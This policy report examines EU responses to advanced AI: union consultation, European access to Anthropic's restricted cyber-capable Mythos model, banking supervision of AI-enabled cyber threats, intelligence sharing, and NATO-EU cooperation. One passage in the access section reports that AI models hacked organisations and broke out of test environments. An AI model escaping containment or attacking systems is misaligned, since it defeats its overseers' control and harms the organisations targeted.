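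The Committee also found that the strategy's section on robotics should cover retraining, job transitions and social dialogue in more depth. On manufacturing, it wanted the Commission to address both employers' concern about the shortage of skilled workers and unions' concern that AI could displace other workers.

On algorithmic management, the opinion calls for an EU framework to ensure transparency, protect workers' rights and give them a means of redress. No employers' representative on the Committee voted against this, six days before BusinessEurope said new legal requirements were unnecessary. The wording made it easier to accept, since a "framework" need not be a law and the same paragraph includes a promise to preserve flexibility for companies. Still, the vote shows that employers can accept some common rules when the text leaves the details open.

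The opinion's weakness is that the Committee delivered it more than three months after the Commission had published the strategy. The Commission does not have to follow it, and the Committee does not say how many seats each group should have or what should happen when they disagree. It does ask for involvement that is "time-efficient" and supports quick decisions, which would suit AGI better than another two-stage procedure. A permanent union seat on the bodies that advise on computing and industrial policy would probably achieve more than another round of written opinions, because unions would see plans before the Commission adopts them.

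### Workers without a union

Many of the people most exposed to AI have no union to represent them. The ETUC says AI is already removing entry-level jobs, but a graduate who never gets hired cannot join a union at work or benefit from a collective agreement there. Freelance translators and illustrators are in a similar position. Union members in secure jobs may even gain from an agreement under which the company protects existing staff and stops recruiting.

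The ETUC speaks for some of these people. In its reply, it asks for equal labour rights for young workers, a ban on contracts without guaranteed hours and easier recognition of disguised employees. But it is accountable to its member unions, which have to decide what to give up when they cannot get everything. The commentary in Social Europe notes that bargaining will not reach everyone and proposes legal rights for workers with or without a union, as well as joint committees of staff and management where no union exists.

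Civil society organisations could represent other missing groups, such as unemployed people, but the treaty gives them no part in the two stages of consultation. Social Platform, a network of social NGOs, complained in its *Reaction to the Quality Jobs Roadmap* that the Commission had not sufficiently recognised the role of civil society organisations, and asked it to consult them while it drafted the Act. These organisations could answer the call for evidence in September, but by then the Commission had already consulted unions and employers on the direction of the law and was about to finish consulting them on its content.

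## European access to Claude Mythos: cybersecurity agencies and sectoral regulators

When the American company Anthropic previewed an AI model called Claude Mythos in April 2026, European cybersecurity agencies and banking supervisors had no right comparable to unions' treaty right to be heard on labour law. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic offered it only to organisations it had vetted. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to a version of it in September, after months of negotiation and a temporary American export ban.

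### April and May 2026: American companies first

The first users joined through Project Glasswing, which allowed them to use Mythos only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* describes a coalition of more than 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic restricted access because a model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Large US banks also had early access, and by May they were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos had flagged, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first testers outside the United States.

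The Dutch national cybersecurity centre warned about Claude Mythos's capabilities, and on 21 April CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, advised defenders to prepare for faster discovery of flaws. By mid-April the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, was gathering information about Mythos and planned to ask banks how well prepared they were, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026).

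Euro area finance ministers wanted access to the model itself. On 4 May, Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis confirmed that the EU was talking to Anthropic about testing companies and banks for the flaws Mythos could find. The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws* reports that the talks made little progress. Michael Theurer, a board member of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called for an official request so that Europe could also benefit from the findings. He argued in it-daily's *Banks worried* that without access to the model, banks could not test which of their weaknesses it would find.

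The ECB did not want banks to wait for access to Mythos before acting. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, said in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), an interview published on 13 May, that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" because attackers could soon have similar tools. The ECB called in the banks in the last week of May, and its outgoing vice-president, Luis de Guindos, declared them broadly unprepared, according to CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks*.

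Elderson and Theurer were both right, because a bank can install overdue updates without access to Mythos but needs access to learn which flaws the model would expose in the bank's own privately written software.

### The export ban and the wait until September

After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access. Techzine reported soon afterwards that the agency was joining Project Glasswing, but it and Anthropic had yet to agree on what ENISA could use and for which purposes. They argued about this for months, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

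On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Global Trade Alert, 2026).

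The ban lasted 18 days, but ENISA waited ten weeks after it ended. The export controls therefore explain only part of the delay, although Business Standard reports that the position of foreign institutions remained unclear even after Washington eased the controls. Euro area banks still had no access in July, according to a report carried by Euronext.

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) puts the delay at three months after the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. It was five months after the first preview in April. By September ENISA still did not have access to a newer version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did the British institute, according to Business Standard's source, so working with a developer early does not guarantee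 access to its next model.

ENISA tested other models besides Anthropic's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that by October the agency and the Commission's Joint Research Centre were testing Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, alongside American and European systems. ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that ENISA also examined how well models from the French company Mistral could find, repair and exploit flaws. These tests help the agency judge what attackers can already do, but they do not replace access to the strongest restricted models.

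The EU gained some bargaining power during the talks when the AI Office's power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August. This may have encouraged Anthropic to settle, though Regnier credited only "constructive engagement". The power is meant for checking whether a developer obeys the law, and does not entitle ENISA, let alone a bank, to use the model to search for flaws in its own systems.

### What sectoral regulators know and can order

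Even with full access to Mythos, ENISA could not have made a bank fix its systems. It is mainly an advisory agency, and it knows less about the daily operations of banks, hospitals and power grids than their supervisors do. Security updates can themselves cause damage, which complicates the standard advice to install them faster. A hospital cannot restart its patient monitors during an operation, and a grid operator may have to test an update for weeks before installing it on the equipment that balances supply and demand. The sectoral regulator knows which of these systems can be stopped for an hour.

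The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, describes the same dilemma in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier AI models* (2026). Experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a usable attack, but the most advanced models can now do it in minutes or hours. A bank that responds by testing its updates less thoroughly risks causing outages itself, and judging where that risk is worth taking requires knowledge of the bank's systems.

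Regulators can also give orders. In ENISA's 2026 report, 70 per cent of organisations named regulatory compliance as the main reason for their cybersecurity spending, according to Giornale di Brescia's *Agenzia europea*. A warning from a supervisor that can check how firms respond and impose penalties is therefore likely to have more effect than the same warning from an adviser.

On 7 July the head of the ECB's supervisory board wrote to bank chief executives about AI-enabled cyber threats (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The ECB expected banks to protect systems connected to the internet first, repair flaws faster and strengthen their monitoring. Each bank also had to submit an action plan by 31 October, with resources, responsibilities and dates. According to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans*, the ECB based this on the Digital Operational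 Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that requires a bank's board to approve its system for managing IT risks. The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took a softer tone that day.

DORA gives the ECB power over banks but not over Anthropic. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* criticises the ECB for pressing banks to act when it could not supply the tool that posed the threat. The criticism is fair but limited, because the ECB mainly demanded basic measures that no developer could block.

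Banking is also an easier case than most. The ECB directly supervises the euro area's largest banks and has specialists in IT risk, whereas hospitals have no equivalent EU supervisor. More than a third of the non-banking organisations that ENISA surveyed felt predominantly unprepared, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

### How one warning reaches a bank

Suppose a developer discovers before release that its new model can break into payment software that many European banks use. The next table shows how the warning would pass from the developer to the banks, based on real authorities and laws.

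| Step | Law | What should happen | Where the warning could stall or be duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to AI Office | AI Act | The developer assesses the risk of cyber misuse and reports it | Few staff to read the report, and trade secrets that limit who else may see it |
| AI Office or developer to ENISA | Cybersecurity Act | ENISA turns the information into advice for all sectors | ENISA depends on others to share what they know |
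| Software manufacturer to ENISA and a national response team | Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer reports flaws that attackers are already using | The duty does not cover a flaw that only the model has found |
| National cybersecurity agencies to companies | NIS2 Directive | Agencies coordinate disclosure and warn important companies, including IT suppliers | Up to 27 versions of one warning, or none where an agency lacks the staff |
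| ESRB to financial authorities | ESRB Regulation | The ESRB warns of danger to the whole financial system | The warning is not binding |
| European Supervisory Authorities to national supervisors | Their founding regulations and DORA | They align supervision and oversee critical IT suppliers | The message may repeat the ESRB's |
| ECB to large banks, national supervisors to smaller ones | Banking supervision law and DORA | Supervisors demand action and check it | Smaller banks may hear later, or hear something different |

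The biggest gap is near the start, where the AI Office may learn of the danger months before anyone else, but the Commission's plans for AI and cybersecurity do not oblige the Office to alert the ECB. The developer could contact the bank's software supplier directly, which is partly how Project Glasswing works. This would be the fastest route, but it would leave a private company to decide whom to warn first.

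The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, will not necessarily fill the gap. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting through a single EU platform. If the model has found a flaw that no attacker has exploited, the manufacturer can report it voluntarily or fix it without disclosing it. National disclosure policies should cover such cases, but ten Member States still have none, although the number with one has risen from 7 to 17 since 2024.

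The ESRB issued its warning on 25 June but did not publish it until 7 July, according to A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026). Also on 7 July, the ECB sent its letter, the Commission adopted its Action Plan, and the three European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets published their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026). Large banks thus had four new EU documents on the same threat in one day. Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, then passed on the ECB's letter in *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*.

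This duplication did little harm, because the authorities had evidently coordinated. The ESRB's announcement welcomed the ECB's letter, as MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* shows, and only the letter required large banks to submit a plan. The supervisory authorities offered their statement as a basis for discussion between supervisors and firms, according to ESMA, the authority responsible for securities markets. Repetition would do more harm if the documents set different deadlines or required the same information in different formats.

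The 116 days banks had to submit their plans are harder to justify, because an attacker with a capable model may need only hours. The ECB had been questioning banks since the spring, however, and did not intend them to postpone repairs until October. A series of letters can improve a bank's general preparedness, but it cannot stop an attack that begins outside working hours. According to ECO, the Commission's own IT department therefore wants automatic defences for certain emergencies, under human supervision.

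The last obstacle is that many banks rely on other companies to run their systems, so a bank can comply fully with the ECB's letter and still be exposed because its supplier has not installed an update. In ENISA's survey, 45 per cent of such IT providers took more than three months to install critical updates on critical systems, and some 43 per cent had not assessed their own cybersecurity for a full year. DORA provides for EU oversight of IT suppliers that the authorities have designated as critical to finance, but smaller providers fall outside it.

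The ECB will compare the plans it receives and share its conclusions with the banks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The comparison could show, for example, that ten banks depend on the same slow supplier, which no single bank would know. Companies seldom share such information with one another. In ENISA's index, information sharing between important companies scored 26 out of 100, against an average of 72 for cybersecurity as a whole.

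### The Action Plan of 7 July 2026

The European Commission's Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence addresses access to the models, the part of the problem that banking supervisors cannot solve. Its three main measures on access were at different stages in early December 2026.

| Measure | Owner | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU capacity to evaluate AI models | Commission | 2027 | Not yet due |
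| Blueprint for structured access | Commission, with ENISA | Last quarter of 2026 | No sign of publication |
| Secure testing platform | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | Last quarter of 2026 | Model tests under way, but no sign that the platform has opened |

The *evaluation capacity* would examine the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, including hacking, and check whether developers' safeguards work. Most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. A European one would make it harder for developers to skip the external testing in the code of practice on the grounds that no qualified evaluator is available.

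In November the AI Office hired two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and the French testing laboratory LNE to develop evaluation tools and assess cyber risks on request. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* does not connect this contract with the planned capacity, so the two are better counted separately.

The *blueprint* is meant to prevent a repeat of the Mythos negotiations. It would set criteria by which developers could give restricted models to EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers. Developers would also be asked to announce their access programmes early. The blueprint would describe what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdrew access, a provision explained by the export ban that Washington had lifted a week before the Commission adopted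 the plan. The Commission will also explore whether the EU and Member States could jointly buy access for general use.

But the blueprint will be guidance and create no new duties for developers. Anthropic could agree with every criterion and still offer ENISA an older model. The blueprint's value depends on whether developers prefer a single set of European criteria to negotiating each case, and on whether the US government lets them follow those criteria.

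Unlike the evaluation capacity, the *testing platform* would let banks, hospitals and public authorities find out whether an AI system helps them defend themselves, for example by trying it on a simulated copy of a payment system. ENISA would control access to the platform and combine the results. Companies that lend existing simulations might receive some of the combined findings, subject to confidentiality rules. The Brussels Times account of the plan lists finance, energy, health, transport and public administration among the sectors that would share in the lessons.

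Participants must supply their own model access and tools and pay their own costs. A bank that Anthropic has not admitted therefore cannot test Mythos on the platform, and small organisations may struggle to pay even when they have access. The platform depends on the blueprint, which has the same deadline. Until the blueprint works, most participants will probably test models that are already on general sale or free to download.

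Flaws must be repaired as well as found, so the plan includes a competition to develop AI systems that help repair them and a pilot campaign for widely used open-source software, in which sponsors such as governments and companies lend staff or AI tools to volunteer maintainers. Both are due in the last quarter of 2026. ENISA has a named role in six of the plan's nine key actions, and all six were due to start or finish in the second half of the year. Some will probably slip, so the Commission should decide in advance which matter most.

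### One European contact point or 27 national ones

A single contact point makes the developer's choice simpler, because Anthropic could vet one agency, sign one agreement and receive one set of questions. This matters when access is deliberately limited to a few users. Small Member States would gain most, since few developers would prioritise their agencies. Software flaws also cross borders, and a bank with branches in 12 countries should not get different instructions in each.

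*AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University in Milan, proposes that the ECB lead a one-off check of the largest banks, with technical support from Anthropic if possible. The results would feed into the annual review in which supervisors set each bank's requirements. This would give the check consequences, but a bank that fears stricter requirements may be less open about its weaknesses.

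The Mythos episode also shows the main disadvantage of negotiating access through ENISA: everyone who relied on the talks had to wait while they dragged on, whereas the British institute had been testing since the spring. A large Member State with a respected agency might have done better alone. National agencies also know their own networks and companies, and some of their information comes from intelligence services that share it with very few partners. If ENISA were the only point of contact, it might receive the model without the information needed to make the results useful.

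ENISA and the Commission should probably negotiate access once for all Member States and share it widely. The terms would name the national agencies and sectoral supervisors that could use the model or receive its findings. Governments should remain free to make their own agreements as well, because one country's early test can help the others if it shares the results. Banks need to know only which supervisor will contact them.

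### Wider access and the risk of leaks

The argument for giving more defenders access is that restricting a model gives them a head start before attackers obtain something similar, but only those with access can use it. The European Commission expects that head start to shrink as open-source models catch up. Participants in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 critical flaws in a month, according to Techzine, and American banks were already repairing flaws in their systems while European banks were still asking to join. Europe also benefited from these repairs because its banks use much of the same software, but it did not benefit from any tests of its own banks' systems.

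However, every additional user brings risks. Someone could steal a password or misuse an account, and a leaked list of unrepaired flaws would be dangerous even if the model stayed secure. Careful users can also lose control of a test. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations, and Business Standard lists this among several cases in which AI broke out of test environments. A regional hospital with two IT specialists would be poorly equipped to prevent such an escape.

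Access is also less useful if nobody can act on the results. Help Net Security reports that flaws are likely to arrive faster than many organisations can check and fix them. Stricter supervision would probably do more than access to Mythos to improve security at an IT provider that takes three months to install an urgent update.

Much of the benefit is available without giving more organisations access to the model. By early June, Anthropic allowed Glasswing participants to share their findings with regulators, security teams and the maintainers of open-source software. This helps with widely used software but not with programs that only one bank uses. For those, ENISA or another vetted body could run the model on a copy of the bank's system and give the results to the bank and its supervisor, similar to what Dombrovskis discussed with Anthropic in May. The bank would have to trust the testers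 with its code, and the testers would need far more staff than a small agency can spare. The service would therefore have to start with the few systems whose failure would stop payments across several countries.

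## Intelligence services: the Niinistö report and the French AI evaluation institute

ENISA can test a model to learn what attackers could do with it, but the tests can't show which foreign governments plan to use it or against whom. National intelligence services are responsible for finding that out, and the Commission has no authority over them. In 2024 Sauli Niinistö, a former president of Finland, proposed that the EU work step by step towards a common service for intelligence cooperation. France acted at national level and placed its AI evaluation institute partly under the office that coordinates security policy for the prime minister.

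### What the services could add

Much of what a government needs to know about advanced AI is public. Negele and colleagues drew on about 300 research papers, official reports and industry analyses, and limited their core review to publications in English. European institutions could therefore follow the technology more closely by hiring people who understand the technical literature, while intelligence services matter most for information that someone is trying to hide.

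| Subject | What a service might find out | What others can see |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI programmes | Secret military projects, undeclared data centres | Published models, research papers, company accounts |
| Theft of model weights | Who is trying to steal them, and with whose help | Suspicious activity in the developer's own network |
| Hostile use of AI | Who ordered an attack, and why | Misuse on the developer's servers, damage to the victim |
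| Supply chains | Hidden owners of a supplier, tampering with equipment | Company registers, customs data, inspections |

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. An intelligence service might learn that a foreign state is recruiting one of the developer's engineers, which the developer would struggle to discover by itself. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies. Those files did not contain model weights, but an employee with the right access could steal weights too.

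AI developers sometimes learn of attacks before the intelligence services do. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to have Chinese state backing had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. The company could see this because the model ran on its own systems. When attackers run a stolen or freely downloadable model on their own computers, the developer cannot see how it is used, so governments depend more on their intelligence services.

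Secret information helps less with predicting when a rival will reach AGI. A spy may report how many chips a laboratory has bought but not whether its next training method will work, because the laboratory's own scientists don't know either. Estimating a rival's progress therefore requires AI researchers with security clearances as well as spies.

### Why they hold back

A report on what a laboratory director said at a private meeting can reveal who was in the room. As more people read the report, a leak becomes more likely and harder to trace. An intelligence service can remove identifying details, but then readers cannot judge how reliable the source is. Under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Member State may withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests.

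A service that shares information normally keeps control over who else may see it. Suppose the Dutch service learns that a hostile state has placed an engineer in a European AI company, and tells its German counterpart. The Germans cannot tell the Commission without Dutch consent, and if the Dutch heard it from an American partner, they have to ask Washington first. A report that combines secrets from ten services may need ten permissions before it can go to a new reader. The same principle limits what the EU and NATO can exchange. It slows sharing but also makes it possible, since a service that ignored it would soon receive very little.

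The services also distrust some of the governments that would receive their information. Charter 97 (2025) reported that large states such as France were cautious about sharing sensitive material, and that pro-Russian governments such as Hungary's made cooperation even harder. A service writing for all 27 member states will include only what it would show the government it trusts least, so one distrusted government limits what the others receive.

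### The EU's analysts without agents

The EU's own intelligence analysis comes from the Single Intelligence Analysis Capacity (SIAC), a partnership formed in 2007. It links INTCEN, the civilian intelligence centre in the EU's diplomatic service, with the intelligence directorate of the EU Military Staff. According to Finabel (2025), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, SIAC's products include morning briefs, threat assessments and oral briefings. Neither body has its own agents. The military directorate works mainly from open sources, with voluntary contributions from national military services. INTCEN also receives reports from EU diplomatic missions.

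INTCEN developed closer to the national governments than to the Commission. Its predecessor began in the Western European Union, an older defence alliance, and moved to the EU after the launch of a common defence policy in 1999. In 2002 it became a directorate in the Council's secretariat, as Statewatch recounts. This history helps explain why a new intelligence unit under the Commission president caused so much trouble.

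Voluntary contributions also make it hard to tell how reliable an assessment is. If SIAC asked all 27 Member States about a foreign AI programme, five might send something useful, ten might send press summaries and the rest might not reply. SIAC could state how many services had contributed, without naming them, so that readers would know whether a finding such as "no evidence of a secret programme" came from a thorough search or from a lack of replies.

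### What Niinistö proposed

Von der Leyen and Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign policy chief, asked Niinistö in March 2024 to assess how well Europe could cope with crises and war. The European Centre of Excellence for Civilian Crisis Management's *Safer Together* sets out his mandate, which covered cooperation between civilian and military bodies, and between public authorities and companies. He delivered a 165-page report on 30 October. According to the European Commission's *Strengthening Europe’s civil and military preparedness and readiness*, it makes around 80 recommendations.

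Niinistö wanted the EU to strengthen its intelligence structures "step-by-step towards a fully-fledged EU service for intelligence cooperation", as Euronews (2024) quotes him. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the service would serve all EU institutions and Member States and could coordinate some work against foreign spies. As a first step, he asked for more staff and expertise for SIAC, European Newsroom (2024) reports. Agence Europe's *Former Finnish President Sauli Niinistö proposes to significantly improve EU’s civil and* also describes a proposed network against sabotage.

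An earlier draft went much further, proposing a new agency that could collect intelligence outside the EU. People familiar with the report told Bloomberg that Member States resisted and the idea was dropped before publication. Governments would have had to create and pay for the agency, so keeping it in the text would probably have achieved little. But the episode shows that settling objections in advance can mean giving up more ambitious proposals. *The Niinistö Report on Preparedness* (Iso-Markku, 2024) concluded that the proposals would bring only minor adjustments to how the EU works.

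The report was meant to guide the Preparedness Union Strategy, which the Commission and Kaja Kallas, Borrell's successor, presented in March 2025. The strategy adopted Niinistö's idea that households should be able to manage alone for 72 hours in an emergency, and planned a comprehensive EU assessment of risks and threats. It did not set up the intelligence service, so the EU continued to rely on SIAC and on the intelligence that governments chose to send it.

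A comprehensive threat assessment could still be useful for AI policy. An AI-assisted attack on power grids would involve energy, cybersecurity and defence officials, who often work from separate assessments. But a joint assessment can only be as good as the contributions to it, and the strategy gave the Commission no new power over those contributions.

### The dispute over the Commission's own unit

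Von der Leyen looked for another way to get information to the Commission. In March 2025 she announced a "Security College", meetings at which all 27 Commissioners would receive regular security updates (Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen to convene a ‘Security College’*). That November, The Irish Times' *EU to set up new intelligence unit under Ursula von der Leyen* (2025) reported that the Commission was setting up an intelligence unit in its secretariat-general and wanted to hire officials from national services. Russia's war against Ukraine and Donald Trump's warnings that he might reduce American security support had prompted the plan. A spokesperson told Eunews and other reporters that the unit would be "quite small", probably with only a handful of staff.

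The Commission argues that its decision-makers need timely intelligence because it now prepares sanctions, responds to crises and supports the defence industry. Ilkka Salmi made this case in *The turn towards security, defence and preparedness* when he was a senior Commission official responsible for security. He had previously led both the Finnish security service and INTCEN, and he now heads the new unit, so he knows the subject well but is hardly neutral. The argument also applies to AI, because an official deciding which models the AI Office should examine first would want to know whether a hostile service was already using one of them.

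Kallas objected that the unit would duplicate the work of INTCEN, which she oversees. She said in November 2025 that the heads of national services had expressly asked her not to create additional contact points in Brussels, and she repeated the criticism before a committee of the European Parliament a year later (Berliner Zeitung's *Von der Leyens neue Geheimdiensteinheit nimmt Arbeit auf*). Kallas has an interest in protecting INTCEN's role, but the national governments have taken a similar position. In conclusions on hybrid threats, the Council of the EU recalled that SIAC is the central contact point for intelligence at EU level.

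The Commission reduced its ambitions for the unit in early 2026. According to Fakti.bg's *Von der Leyen builds new intelligence unit in the European Commission*, the unit would focus on risks to the Commission's own policies and leave most intelligence exchange to INTCEN. In July the Commission created it as the "Security College Secretariat", effective 1 September. It monitors security developments and prepares strategic assessments for von der Leyen and the other Commissioners, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches new security analysis unit amid rising geopolitical tensions*. Von der Leyen told Parliament in October that the procedures for exchanging intelligence with Member States would not change.

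By early December the unit was at work, with officers from six national services, including those of France, Germany and the Netherlands. France's participation is surprising because in July the opposition deputy Aurélien Saintoul had written that it was among several Member States with reservations about the original plan. In *Renforcement des capacités de renseignement de la Commission européenne*, he asked the French government to confirm that its services would not send classified information directly to the Commission. But a government that lends an officer can still decide what that officer may pass on, and it can see up close how the Commission uses the information.

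Loba, in *This is not the time to create illusions of security*, called the original idea ineffective and even dangerous. The smaller version seems unlikely to do much harm, as it mostly gives the Commission more readers and few new sources. According to Adevărul's *Comisia Europeană și-a creat propria unitate de „spionaj”*, it will use INTCEN's analyses, advise on what needs investigating and later review the security implications of new EU policies. Its main benefit may be better questions, since someone who knows that the Commission is about to subsidise a data centre can ask who really owns the centre's equipment supplier. The danger is that national services, unsure which office will see their reports, will send less to both INTCEN and the new unit.

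### INESIA and the UK AI Security Institute

France announced its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit. The institute has no legal personality and brings together four existing bodies. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how attackers break into systems. Inria, the research institute for computer science, develops methods for evaluating AI, and the LNE laboratory has long tested products. PEReN provides data scientists to the authorities that regulate digital platforms.

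Two government departments steer INESIA: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for business. Neither of France's main intelligence services is a member. But the General Secretariat also oversees ANSSI and handles classified information, so it can connect secret warnings with technical work. If an intelligence service suspected that a hostile group was using a particular downloadable model to write malicious software, the General Secretariat could ask for tests of that model without telling every researcher why. The researchers might be able to publish their results even if the original warning stayed secret.

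INESIA's published roadmap for 2026 and 2027 covers support for regulators, systemic risks, and the performance and reliability of AI. France has also joined other countries' AI institutes in tests, including one that measured how well models' safeguards work in ten languages. This is ordinary evaluation work, and it does not show how far secret intelligence influences the choice of tests. INESIA's members can also help at EU level, as LNE already does under its contract with the AI Office.

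The structure avoids the cost of a new agency, but each member keeps its own staff and priorities. None of the four members is a trade union or civil society organisation. The business directorate exists partly to support French companies, so its position could become awkward if INESIA had to publish damaging results about a French developer. The General Secretariat has more reason than the directorate to keep such results secret, though less reason to protect the company.

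The UK AI Security Institute has more direct links with the security services. It belongs to the ministry for science and technology, has its own technical staff and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. In February 2025 the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name and announced that it would work with the defence ministry's laboratory and form a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. The government also said that the institute would not decide what counts as bias. These security links may have helped the institute gain developers' trust, but people worried about discrimination have to seek help elsewhere.

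### The AI Act's national security exemption

Intelligence services also use AI, and the AI Act largely exempts this use. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company carries out the activity.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A program that only an intelligence service uses to search intercepted messages falls outside the Act, even if a company built it. If the police later use the same program to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use. A supplier that sells one system for both purposes must comply with the Act, but the intelligence service's own use stays exempt. The exclusion refers to AI systems, so a developer that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market probably keeps its duties for the model even if an intelligence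 service is a customer.

Governments have good reasons for the exemption. Publishing the details of a system that detects foreign agents would help those agents avoid it, and the treaties give the EU little power in this field. But the government that wants the exemption also describes the system's purpose, so a ministry could present the surveillance of a protest movement as national security, although it looks more like policing. In a 2020 judgment on the retention of communications data, the EU's Court of Justice held that governments cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but someone has to know about a system before they can challenge it.

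The AI Act does not oblige anyone to tell the AI Office when a fully exempt system fails dangerously, although a civilian system built on the same model could fail in the same way. An intelligence service can still warn the office voluntarily, perhaps leaving out the military details. A strategy could make that easier by naming one security-cleared official there who is authorised to receive such warnings.

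### Decisions based on secret assessments

Suppose a government has a classified assessment that a rival state will probably reach AGI by 2030. In response, the government proposes to spend billions on data centres, shorten public consultations and move money from retraining to computing. Trade unions, academics and most members of parliament are not allowed to read the assessment. Unions therefore cannot judge whether the threat justifies the cut to retraining, and researchers cannot check whether the analysts overestimated the effect of extra chips.

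Secrecy also gives an advantage to whoever presents the assessment. A minister can quote the alarming passage and leave out the doubts, and those who have read the full text may not correct the minister in public. Governments and parliaments use several remedies, though each has a weakness.

One option is to give *security clearances* to some people who would otherwise be excluded. Borrell (2021) explained that members of the European Parliament needed a clearance from their national authorities to attend classified INTCEN briefings, which took place in a restricted room. This lets some elected politicians question the analysts, but they cannot repeat the answers to colleagues or voters. A trade union or university could nominate a cleared expert in the same way. The expert could say whether the assessment supported the policy but not explain why, so the organisation would have to trust the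 expert.

*Declassified summaries* reach many more people. Niinistö recommended using declassified assessments in public to expose those behind hybrid attacks, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publishes its judgements on how AI will affect cyber threats. But the government chooses what goes into a summary. An official review under Lord Butler found that the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. A useful summary has to include the analysts' doubts and their level of confidence.

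*Parliamentary oversight committees* can ask for more than the government volunteers. France's parliamentary delegation on intelligence has eight members, and the British Intelligence and Security Committee has nine. Such small groups can keep secrets, but they are hardly representative. French law also bars the delegation from seeing exchanges with foreign services. If an EU assessment combined secrets from ten countries, a national committee might see only its own country's part, and the European Parliament has no power to oversee the national services that supplied the rest.

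The Commission's new unit has had little outside scrutiny so far. Its budget, exact membership and rules on access to classified information are not public. *EU Intelligence Service*, a written question by the MEP De Masi (2025), asked whether the plan was a first step towards Niinistö's service and whether Kallas had agreed to it. Commissioner Serafin (2026) replied almost four months later, answering five such questions in two short paragraphs. He said that an intelligence cell was one option and would work with the diplomatic service, but did not say whether Kallas had agreed, although disclosing this would not have endangered any agent.

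Governments could publish more than they do, because most of the secrecy protects an intelligence service's sources and methods, while a policy debate usually needs only its conclusions and how confident it is in them. A union arguing about retraining, for example, needs to know that the government is planning for AGI by 2030, how likely the analysts think that is, and whether the plan would still make sense if they were wrong by ten years. Where even the conclusion has to stay secret, a security-cleared panel that includes opposition politicians and independent AI researchers should examine it before the government commits money based on it.

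## NATO and the EU: cooperation on AI with limits on shared secrets

NATO's members, like national intelligence services, control who else may read the secrets they share. Only 23 of the 32 members are in the EU, and one of the others, Türkiye, has a long-running dispute with Cyprus, an EU member. NATO and the EU still work together on new technologies, but mostly through informal meetings and unclassified papers.

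### Why an EU AI strategy needs NATO

NATO's *Relations with the European Union* lists the 23 countries that belong to both organisations. Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta are in the EU but not NATO, while the nine allies outside the EU include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Türkiye. NATO therefore gives most EU Member States a regular place to discuss military AI with the United States.

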